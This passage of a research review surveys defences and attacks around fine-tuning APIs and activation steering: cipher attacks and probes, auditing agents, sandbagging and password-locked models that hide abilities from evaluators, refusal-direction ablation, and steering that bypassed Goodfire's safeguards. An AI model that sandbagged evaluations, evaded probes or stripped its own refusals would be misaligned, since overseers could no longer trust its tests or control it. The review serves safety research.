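| Data, both models and standard requests | 35.6% |
| Data, both models and adapted requests | 47.7% |
| All six tools | 56.2% |

The agent caught every attack at least some of the time. It learned two secret codes from the training examples, wrote harmful requests in them and decoded the replies. An audit with access to the data and both models took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning.

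The 56.2% figure is fragile because its false-alarm rate rests on only 100 audits of honest jobs. A 1% rate therefore allows one false alarm, and one more high score for an honest job would force a stricter threshold. When Egler and colleagues removed only the agent's ability to run code, the detection rate dropped to 4.2%, which is hard to believe as an effect of that one tool. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the agent detected about 60% of harmful jobs with or without code execution, a difference of less than a percentage point.

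Combining audits seems to help. In another experiment, ten agents examined each job and an eleventh reviewed their work. With access to only the data and the models, this team detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms. A single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%, also with no false alarms. The team approach requires roughly ten times as many audits.

The provider could also give an agent the two models' logits, which customers rarely see. *CANARY* (2026), from researchers at the software company Intuit, describes logit diff amplification, which makes rare behaviour easier to spot. It takes the difference between the tuned and original logits, multiplies it by a chosen number and adds the result to the tuned logits. Suppose a model can only comply or refuse, and the logit for complying is 6 below the logit for refusing in the original and 4 below in the tuned version. The chance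 of complying has risen from 0.2% to 1.8%, which a short test could easily miss. Adding the difference of 2 twice makes the two logits equal, so the amplified model complies half the time. Honest training also changes the logits, so the auditor can use amplified replies to decide what to investigate, but not to estimate how often customers would see that behaviour.

The Intuit researchers' own method compares the two models without needing examples labelled as harmful or safe. They report perfect detection on four model architectures when 1% of the training data was contaminated. This is promising for detecting attacks that hide a few bad examples among many good ones, but it does not show that the method would catch a harmful job with no bad examples.

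### Probes on the model in use

The provider's last chance to intervene is when the customer uses the model. A text filter can't screen a request whose meaning is hidden, but the tuned model has to decode that meaning to answer. The model's activations should therefore contain the meaning, and a probe might detect it there.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this called CIFR. The researchers tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on several harmless tasks and on harmful material in seven codes. They then trained one simple probe on middle-layer activations at the last token of each request. They used activations from many tuned models so that the probe would detect signs of harm that survive fine-tuning. They left three of the codes out of the probe's training to test whether it could detect harm in unfamiliar codes.

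| Monitor | Four familiar codes | New variant of a familiar letter code | New variant of a familiar text-hiding code | New family of codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet, told to look for codes | 46% to 100% | 100% | 81% | 99.5% or more |
| The tuned model judging itself | 87% to 99.9% | 99.7% | 89% | 99.7% |
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

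The probe detected more than 99% of harmful requests in six of the seven codes and 96.8% in the seventh. Claude did as well or better on codes that looked like gibberish, which are obviously suspicious. It did much worse on codes that hid a message inside normal-looking text, where the probe was most useful. On requests to the honestly tuned models, the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time.

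The probe did poorly on unfamiliar codes when trained only on plain text, but adding a single family of codes to its training improved it dramatically. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, from applying an existing probe, without retraining it, to versions of Llama 3.1 tuned to understand codes. The probe's AUROC reached 98.85%, which means that a random harmful text scored higher than a random harmless one 98.85% of the time. The probe had done much worse before the tuning, presumably because the model couldn't read the codes. The two studies used different kinds of probe, which may explain why one needed more preparation.

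Probes also take little extra compute, since they reuse numbers the model computes anyway, whereas a text monitor has to run a second model over the whole reply. This low compute use is a large part of their appeal for misuse monitoring, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

The CIFR researchers did not test an attacker who knows about the probe and trains the model to avoid it. Other researchers have shown that attacks optimised against such defences can get round them, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) acknowledges. This would be harder for an API customer than for someone with the weights, because the customer can't see the activations or the probe's score. The customer could still learn something from which requests the provider blocks.

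The CIFR researchers also did not test the attack that Davies and colleagues describe. A probe might help because Davies and colleagues suspect that their training only teaches the model a new way to express an answer it has already computed. If they are right, that answer should leave traces in the activations. But the attack uses requests that contain harmful text for a permitted purpose, so a probe that reacts to harmful text in general would also flag an honest customer who is moderating a forum.

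### What false alarms cost

Even a very accurate detector can flag more harmless jobs than malicious ones, because most customers are honest. If a service receives 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and 100 are malicious, a detector that catches 99% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 99 malicious jobs and 999 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its flags would be right.

| Hypothetical detector | Malicious jobs caught | Honest jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
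|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 56.2% detection, 1% false alarms (the auditing agent's rates) | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent checks, each with 99% detection and 1% false alarms | 98 | 10 | 91% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising the detection rate, but a low false-alarm rate is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, a provider would need to test its detector on about 3,000 honest jobs without a false alarm, whereas Egler and colleagues had only five honest jobs.

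The last row shows why a provider might run a cheap check on every job and a more careful one on the jobs that the first check flags. Its figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. The auditing agent gave high scores to a model tuned on Kashmiri text, partly because the model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and to one tuned on protein data, because the agent mistook the data for false medical information. A second AI auditor could easily make the same mistakes. A human expert might not, but would need to read Kashmiri or know about proteins.

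Monitoring has the same problem on a larger scale, because it examines every request. A probe that wrongly flagged 0.4% of honest requests would raise 4,000 false alarms per million.

A false alarm can stop a customer from launching a product. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file for all the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, although the same file worked with GPT-3.5. The customer had run the data through OpenAI's own moderation model at a very strict setting and found nothing, so they had no idea what to fix. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer said that a model trained on data about plans for data analysis had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although the same dataset had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had made an update to prevent this from happening again. Outsiders can't confirm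 that either dataset was harmless, but in both cases the provider can't explain its decision to the customer in detail without also helping attackers.

A provider's response to a flag therefore matters as much as the detector's accuracy. A one-day delay for human review would inconvenience 999 honest customers, but closing their accounts would be indefensible when nine flags in ten are wrong.

### A job that looks exactly like an honest one

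All the data checks so far rely on a malicious job leaving some trace in its data, but the harmless preference data that Yoon and colleagues used for their attack in May 2026 contains almost none. They had five leading models check each example ten times for signs of malicious intent. Four, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged nothing, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 8% of the examples. The five models flagged between 62% and 100% of the examples from three older attacks that also used harmless data.

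A customer trying to reduce wrongful refusals could submit the same data as the attacker, so the auditors weren't being careless. Even inspecting the whole dataset can't distinguish the two jobs, and a filter that rejected the attacker would also reject the honest customer.

The tuned model's behaviour, however, is easy to judge in this case, because the attack has no trigger and ordinary harmful requests expose it. GPT-4o answered 12% of such requests before tuning and 59% after. A provider could therefore send the model 20 of them, chosen at random, and raise an alarm if it answered seven or more. This test would miss the tuned model less than 1% of the time and would wrongly flag the original equally rarely.

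Yet OpenAI made the tuned models available to the researchers, so its checks either missed the change or let it through. The checks were active, because OpenAI consistently blocked one of the older attacks on the GPT-4.1 models. Yoon and colleagues gave their auditors only the data, so we don't yet know how well an agent like Egler's would do with access to the tuned model. In principle, this should be one of its easier cases.

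A behaviour test also changes what counts as a false alarm. If an honest customer's model answers most harmful requests, the alarm is correct even though the customer did nothing wrong. The provider doesn't have to decide who is malicious. It can decline to release the model, explain which test it failed and offer to retrain it with examples of appropriate refusals, though too many would bring back the problem the customer was trying to fix. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals a little, so the provider would also have to decide how much weakening to accept.

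Behaviour tests are weakest when a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger, which is also when inspecting the training data helps most. An attacker would therefore want harmless-looking data and a trigger that nobody could guess from it. The closest example in Egler and colleagues' experiments was a model trained on lists of numbers that a misaligned model had written. The data contained no hint of the attack's purpose, and of the eight attacks, their agent caught this one least often.

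## What can an auditor find by fine-tuning a model?

The training that removes a model's refusals can also show an auditor what the model is able to do, which prompting alone can't establish. Suppose an auditor tries fifty ways of prompting a model to solve a set of problems, and the best one gets 40% right. The model can solve at least 40% of them, but a fifty-first prompt might get 70%. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so trying more prompts can raise the lower bound on the model's ability but can't establish an upper bound.

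*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well when asked. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, even if nobody has found that prompt. A prompt that supplies the ability doesn't count, so an auditor may ask a model to translate like a professional but may not paste in a French–English dictionary.

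A model can perform below its ability for simple reasons, such as misreading the format of a test, or because it refuses to answer. Auditors worry most about deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. A developer could train a model to do badly on safety tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or a future model might sandbag without anyone having intended it.

Fine-tuning on a correct answer, called a demonstration, raises the probability of every token in it. If the model already has what it needs to solve the problem and only a learned habit stops it, a small change to the weights can be enough. Teaching the model a subject it doesn't know takes far more data.

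### Models with a password

To test this on models whose hidden ability they could measure, Greenblatt and colleagues trained capable models to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning the models on prompts without the password.

On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because the letter of the right option provides so little information. Training on one kind of mathematics problem also restored the ability to solve the other kinds, even when each had its own password.

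Poor demonstrations worked less well. A locked model trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed the weaker model, but often stayed far below its own full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem will grow if models become better than the people who write the demonstrations.

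*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 comparison by Hofstätter and colleagues, who tried to unlock such models with worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals and training on correct answers. The methods that involved fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

A password lock is simple and added late in training, so natural underperformance might be harder to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models that had the lock from the start of training. Fine-tuning still unlocked them, but it took two to four times as many demonstrations.

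### When nobody can write the answer

An auditor who can't write a correct answer may still be able to recognise one, for example by running the code. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs only that, but it can strengthen only the behaviour that the model produces. In one common version, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets the score

(reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

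If one answer in eight is right, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so training makes answers like the right one more likely. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing about how to do better.

Greenblatt and colleagues had this problem with other reinforcement methods. They recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem. One of their methods used rounds of 640 attempts. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a round of that size has only a 6% chance of containing a success.

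Jang and colleagues trained models to exploit this weakness. One learned to give wrong answers on a four-option biology test, and reinforcement training raised its score from 25% to over 50%. Another learned to pick the shortest option, and its score stayed flat under reinforcement training, even though it followed its rule less reliably than the first model. Presumably a model with a fixed rule gives nearly the same answer every time it attempts a question, so the training has little to compare, and it also rewards the rule whenever the shortest option is right.

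They also built a model that passed about 65% of coding tests normally but 20% when the task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement training did not restore its performance, but supervised training on correct solutions restored it in about 100 steps, even though the solutions came from a smaller model. Greenblatt and colleagues' weak demonstrations included many mistakes, whereas Jang and colleagues filtered theirs for quality, so a weak teacher may be good enough if the auditor can check its work.

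Researchers trained these models to underperform. Jang and colleagues found that leading models could reason explicitly about holding back during training if they knew enough about their situation, but were less inclined to hold back.

### A contest between two teams

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a more realistic trial. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were underperforming. The auditors first spent 160 person-hours without training the models, then got another 80 hours in which they could fine-tune them.

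| Model | What the first team had made | Auditors' suspicion before training | Suspicion after training | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% | Right |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% | Wrong |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% | Right |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% | Wrong |
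| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% | Wrong |

Before fine-tuning, the auditors were right only about Oak, and they named Cedar as the one model they would deploy. Cedar had learned to match the token probabilities of a smaller model, so its mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker system. The auditors then fine-tuned Cedar on one correct answer for each of several tests, and its scores rose sharply.

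The auditors missed Oak's underperformance because they ran out of time. They trained it on other tests, saw no change in its hacking score and cleared it. When the researchers later trained it on a single hacking demonstration, its score rose by 35 percentage points. An auditor can therefore miss selective underperformance by training the model on the wrong task.

Training the models not to refuse didn't help either. Refusals almost disappeared, but scores on most tests fell. Hofstätter and colleagues had some success with this method, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that earlier studies used training data much closer to the tests.

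Five models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed. Taylor and colleagues also think the auditors exaggerated their confidence because the rules rewarded it. The contest is more informative about elicitation than about detection. One demonstration of the right task fully restored the performance of both underperforming models, but it also improved some harmless ones. Auditors who only want to know how capable a model is don't have to explain the improvement. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train away possible sandbagging without first trying to prove it exists.

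### Does the training reveal an ability or teach it?

A higher score after training can also mean that the auditor taught the model something. The clearest case in the contest was noughts and crosses. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration, and most models' scores rose to nearly 100%.

Oak is a less obvious case. Its password raised its hacking score by 13 points, but the demonstration raised it by 35, so the lock can't account for the other 22. The demonstration may have taught Oak to use its tools better, or to use knowledge that neither the password nor ordinary prompts had brought out.

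The auditors' procedure could also have inflated the gains. They saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that improved most. If ten versions all had a true score of 50% on a 100-question test and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 58% on average by luck alone. Testing the chosen version on fresh questions would remove this bias.

It also helps to compare the suspect model with one known to be honest. In the contest, one demonstration raised the trusted model's score by 10 points on some reasoning tasks, so a gain of that size was weak evidence of sandbagging. A coding demonstration raised the trusted model's reasoning score by the same amount, which weakened the auditors' hope of detecting hidden ability by looking for gains that spread from one task to another.

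The distinction doesn't matter if attackers can fine-tune the model or download its weights, because they can teach it whatever the auditor taught it. The higher score is then the relevant one. If attackers can only send prompts, that score may overstate the danger.

### Can training predict what prompts will achieve?

Che and colleagues tested how well a model's score after fine-tuning can estimate the effect of attacks that nobody has thought of yet. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about biology, to Llama 3 8B. This gave them 65 models, counting versions saved at different stages. They attacked each model with five methods that change only the prompt and six that change the activations or weights.

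| Model | Score on hazardous biology questions | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| After representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| After ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| After TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Guessing would score 25%, so an auditor who used only prompts would conclude that representation rerouting had removed almost all the knowledge. Short fine-tuning brought most of it back. In the first row, which serves as a control, the same kinds of attack raised the original model's score by only one point, so they evidently taught it little biology. This suggests that the rerouted model had kept the knowledge all along. TAR resisted fine-tuning better, but it badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

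The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of the 65, it also matched or beat attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts could achieve.

This is sensible, but the estimate can be very loose. For the model with representation rerouting, it is 38 points higher than anything the prompts achieved, and a developer could fairly say that no known prompt comes close. The five exceptions show that the estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit either. All 65 models descend from the same small Llama model, and many are successive versions of one another, so the results provide much less evidence than 65 independent tests would.

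### Worst-case tests before release

A developer can't withdraw a model's weights once it has published them, so it has good reason to try malicious fine-tuning before release. However, Che and colleagues note that Meta did not report any such tests before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, the open model it released in August 2025, to estimate how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers removed the model's refusals and also tried to increase its ability. They concluded that the tuned model was less capable overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. The tuned model might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology, and the training barely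 improved its hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the tuned model did not reach the High level in either field.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that limited training data and simple tools may have led them to underestimate the worst case. But they didn't fine-tune the other open models in the same way, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also warn against judging each release only by how much risk it adds to the last, since small increases could add up to a serious danger.

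A model that was resisting the training could also produce the flat hacking results. Jang and colleagues modelled one of their experiments on OpenAI's biology test, and their locked model's answers got worse during training when it saw a sign of an evaluation. But gpt-oss improved in biology. Supervised training on successful hacking examples also didn't raise its hacking score, although similar training quickly restored Jang and colleagues' models. OpenAI's explanation, that gpt-oss had already had extensive training in general agent skills, is therefore more likely.

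The conclusion covers one model and was soon out of date. By April 2026, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 11 points higher than gpt-oss on Epoch AI's index. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, treats worst-case fine-tuning as necessary before any open-weight release, along with testing other changes a user could make, such as merging two models. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of attacks and tests, which would make it easier to compare results across developers.

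### Discoveries made through public services

Researchers have made important findings by fine-tuning models through commercial services open to any customer. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It showed that a customer who trains a model on one narrow, harmful task can change its behaviour broadly.

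The same year, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that doesn't mention it. They told one model to love cats and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models when Cloud and colleagues tuned them through OpenAI's API. People who screen training data can't filter out a trait that they can't detect in it.

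Other researchers have since studied both findings in open models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 41%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before such training can help predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. That experiment required access to activations, which commercial fine-tuning services don't give their customers.

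Nief and colleagues used open models to study the number lists, and their work shows what a closed service hides. They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 table contains 16.8 million weights. LoRA represents the change to this table as the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by *r* and *r* by 4,096, so at a rank *r* of 8 it trains only about 66,000 numbers.

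The effect of fine-tuning can depend heavily on the LoRA rank. Researchers trained an open model, Qwen2.5 7B, on numbers generated by a copy with a preference for wolves, then asked it about its own preferences. It mentioned wolves in 9% of answers before training, and afterwards in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. At rank 32, the rate fell to 13% when they left out the standard instruction that had come before every training example.

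They conclude from this that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. That is well supported for the open models they tested but less certain for OpenAI's, because OpenAI doesn't say how its service trains a model. OpenAI may use LoRA at a rank where the effect is strong, or GPT-4o may behave differently from Qwen, and an outsider can't change the rank to find out.

### What researchers lose when a service closes

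OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and open models will replace it for only some kinds of research. Open models are better for finding out why something happens, since researchers can change any part of the training and examine the resulting model's internals. The best open models are only a few months behind the leading closed ones, so researchers don't need GPT-4.1 to study how training a model on one behaviour changes others.

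Testing open models can't show whether the problem exists in a product that millions of people use. Researchers who test only open models could also miss an effect. Nief and colleagues found no sign of hidden traits passing between copies of Llama 3.1, so a team that had tried only that model might have given up. Each fine-tuning service that closes leaves fewer commercial models to check.

Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the 2023 attacks on the original models, and nobody outside can test whether a better judge would have scored them differently. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

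### What an auditor would want instead

A public service was never a very good tool for auditing, because its providers designed it for customers with products to build.

| | Public fine-tuning service | Service for auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider rejects harmful examples | No filter, so the auditor can train on the dangerous task being tested |
| Training method | A few standard methods | A loss function of the auditor's choice |
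| Starting model | Available until the provider retires it | A fixed copy that stays available for repeat tests |
| Refusals | The usual safety training | A version without refusal training |

The data filter is the most serious obstacle. The best way to measure a hidden ability is to train the model on correct examples of the same task, but a good filter should reject those examples when the task is dangerous biology or hacking. An auditor who uses harmless examples instead risks repeating the mistake with Oak.

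Auditors who could control the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, could run experiments that a standard service doesn't support. For example, Nief and colleagues cite work in which researchers made a model ignore certain tokens during training, and the model no longer picked up the hidden trait. An auditor could also add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which should limit how much the model learns.

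A fixed starting copy matters because the evidence is the difference between the model's scores before and after training. If the provider updates the model between the two tests, the auditor can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training.

An auditor who has a version of the model without refusal training doesn't have to remove the refusals and won't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. But that version may still sandbag. Cedar and Oak kept underperforming after the auditors had trained away almost all their refusals, so an auditor would still need to fine-tune the model on correct answers.

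## What does steering a model's activations make possible?

Attackers can steer a model's activations to suppress its refusals, and auditors can steer them to see how the model behaves when it is less aware that it is being tested.

### How steering works

The basic operation is

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where *h* is the list of activations at one position in the text, *v* is a direction (a list of the same length) and α is the strength. The software usually makes the same addition at every position.

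Suppose a researcher wants a model to write more formally. They run it on a set of formal texts and a set of casual ones, and average the activations for each set. If the model had only two activations, the averages might be (4, 3) for formal texts and (1, −1) for casual ones. The difference, (3, 4), points from casual to formal. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Adding α*v* with α = 5 moves a casual text's activations from (1, −1) to (4, 3), the formal average. With α = 2.5 they move halfway, and a negative α makes the writing more casual.

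The researcher can also erase the direction by subtracting however much of *v* each text contains. A text at (4, 2) contains 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4 units of *v*, and subtracting 4*v* leaves (1.6, −1.2), which contains none. Erasing therefore removes the formality signal completely instead of shifting it by a fixed amount.

This method picks up every difference between the two sets, so if the formal texts were also longer, *v* would partly represent length. Another way to find directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the company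 turned the feature up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Erasing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

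Someone with the weights can make the erasure permanent by editing them so that no layer can write to that direction. The result is mathematically the same as erasing it during each reply. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests:

| Model | Requests answered before | After, with the default system message | After, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
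| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama 2 models kept much of their protection when given their default system message, which contains safety guidelines. An attacker who runs the model can leave the message out.

The edit cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and, unlike fine-tuning on harmful data, needed no examples of harmful answers. It also did little damage. Among the largest models of the five families, the worst loss on the MMLU exam was 1.4 points, and Llama 3 70B lost 0.1. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss.

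Arditi and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also said the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. Researchers still use the method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Later work has challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, and found that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

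*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. So one direction can be enough for an attacker, who only needs to control whether a model refuses, even though it doesn't fully describe how the model refuses.

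### Directions that have nothing to do with harm

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested steering in directions unrelated to refusal. They steered three small open models in 1,000 random directions each and sent them 100 harmful requests, all of which the models refused without steering. With steering, Llama 3.1 8B answered 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%. Steering at this strength lowered Llama's MMLU score by less than 1%.

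Success rates differed widely between subjects. Llama answered 13% of the requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those for sexual content. If a request has a 13% chance of success with each random direction, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries twenty directions has a 94% chance of at least one success. If the chance per direction is 0.1%, that falls to 2%.

Steering with features from a learned dictionary was no safer than steering in random directions. Of 1,000 features in Llama 3.1 8B, 817 made the model answer at least one of the 100 requests, and the worst made it answer 35. The most harmful features had labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". One of the researchers reports in a blog post, *Rogue Scalpel*, that steering the model towards a language had similar effects, from 0.9% harmful answers for Arabic to 12.4% for Russian. The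 researcher suspects that other models would rank the languages differently.

Korznikov and colleagues also combined random directions that had each worked on one request, and the combined direction worked on many other requests. They needed only to steer the model and read its replies. This attack used stronger steering, so the small MMLU loss doesn't apply to it. Its success varied widely between models and was much lower on Qwen2.5 32B.

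Two studies found larger effects with directions that a developer might choose. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models towards traits such as sycophancy and openness. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examines directions meant to make models more compliant or better at producing data in a fixed format.

| Study | Steered towards | Model | Harmful requests answered |
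|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Random directions | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6%, up from 0% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Dictionary features | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6%, up from 0% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Combined random directions | Llama 3.1 70B | 50.4%, about twice the rate for single random directions |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Combined random directions | Falcon3 7B | 63.4%, against 5.7% for single random directions |
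| Li and colleagues | "Self-awareness" | Qwen2.5 14B | 42%, up from 4% |
| Li and colleagues | "Self-awareness", plus a simple jailbreak prompt | Qwen2.5 14B | 80% |
| *Steering Externalities* | Compliance or format, plus adaptive jailbreaks | Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma | Up to 99% |

The last two figures combine steering with jailbreak prompts, which sometimes succeed without it. In Li and colleagues' tests, steering never raised the success rate by more than 57 percentage points, so the jailbreak prompt that reached 80% with steering must have worked on at least 23% of requests by itself. Without jailbreak prompts, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 points.

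Steering in some directions made the models safer, but it was hard to predict which ones from their labels. Steering towards a trait labelled "coordinate with AI" reduced successful attacks. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights did too, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

### Why does harmless steering weaken refusals?

The two groups disagree about the cause. Li and colleagues measured how closely each trait's direction lined up with the refusal direction. In five of their six models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in how much steering helped or hindered one kind of jailbreak. Steering weakened safety when the trait's direction pointed away from refusal and strengthened it when the direction pointed towards refusal. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such pattern.

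Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their harmful features and the refusal direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction also overlaps very little with any fixed one, typically by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, on a scale where 1 means identical. But 387 of the 1,000 random directions made Llama answer at least five of the requests.

An experiment by Li and colleagues helps reconcile these findings. They removed the part of each trait's direction that lay along the refusal direction and steered again. The effect on safety shrank by only about 15% to 25% on average in the larger models. So overlap is good at predicting whether a trait will help or hurt safety, but most of the effect remains without it. The researchers suggest that refusal may involve further directions, or that later layers may rebuild the removed part.

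*Steering Externalities* found that steering for a harmless purpose made the usual openings of a refusal less likely. Earlier fine-tuning studies had found that much of a model's protection depends on those first words. A steering direction could therefore weaken refusals just by changing how replies begin, whatever else it represents.

Steering may also change a model's values more broadly. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026) links steering to the wider misbehaviour that researchers first saw after narrow fine-tuning.

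### What a hosted steering service exposes

All these experiments require changing a model's activations, and companies have rarely sold access that allows this. The main commercial example was Ember, a service from the interpretability company Goodfire, which ran two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Ember's customers could search for a labelled feature and turn it up or down, or describe the behaviour they wanted and let the software choose the features. Goodfire's *Quickstart* shows how to set conditional rules, such as turning up a humour feature whenever the model talks like a pirate, or stopping the reply if the pirate features become too strong. Customers could also see which features were active at each token and the logits for the next token. Goodfire promoted the service partly as a safety tool that could detect a jailbreak attempt and turn up the model's refusal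 feature.

McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists three safeguards: the company removed features linked to harmful content, filtered users' requests and the model's replies, and considered safety researchers' requests for the removed features. It removed about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model, although these figures include features that never activated.

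Korznikov and colleagues got past these safeguards. They used Goodfire's public commercial service to steer Llama 3.1 8B with the "brand identity" feature at the default settings, and the model complied with harmful requests. In one reply, it said that it wouldn't write a scam email and then wrote one. The researchers present a few examples but no success rate, so their results don't show how often the safeguards fail.

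Removing features with harmful labels couldn't have prevented this, because the label was harmless. Testing each feature in advance would be difficult, since a feature that made the model comply with one harmful request usually didn't work on the next. A provider would do better to check the replies, as it can with a fine-tuned model.

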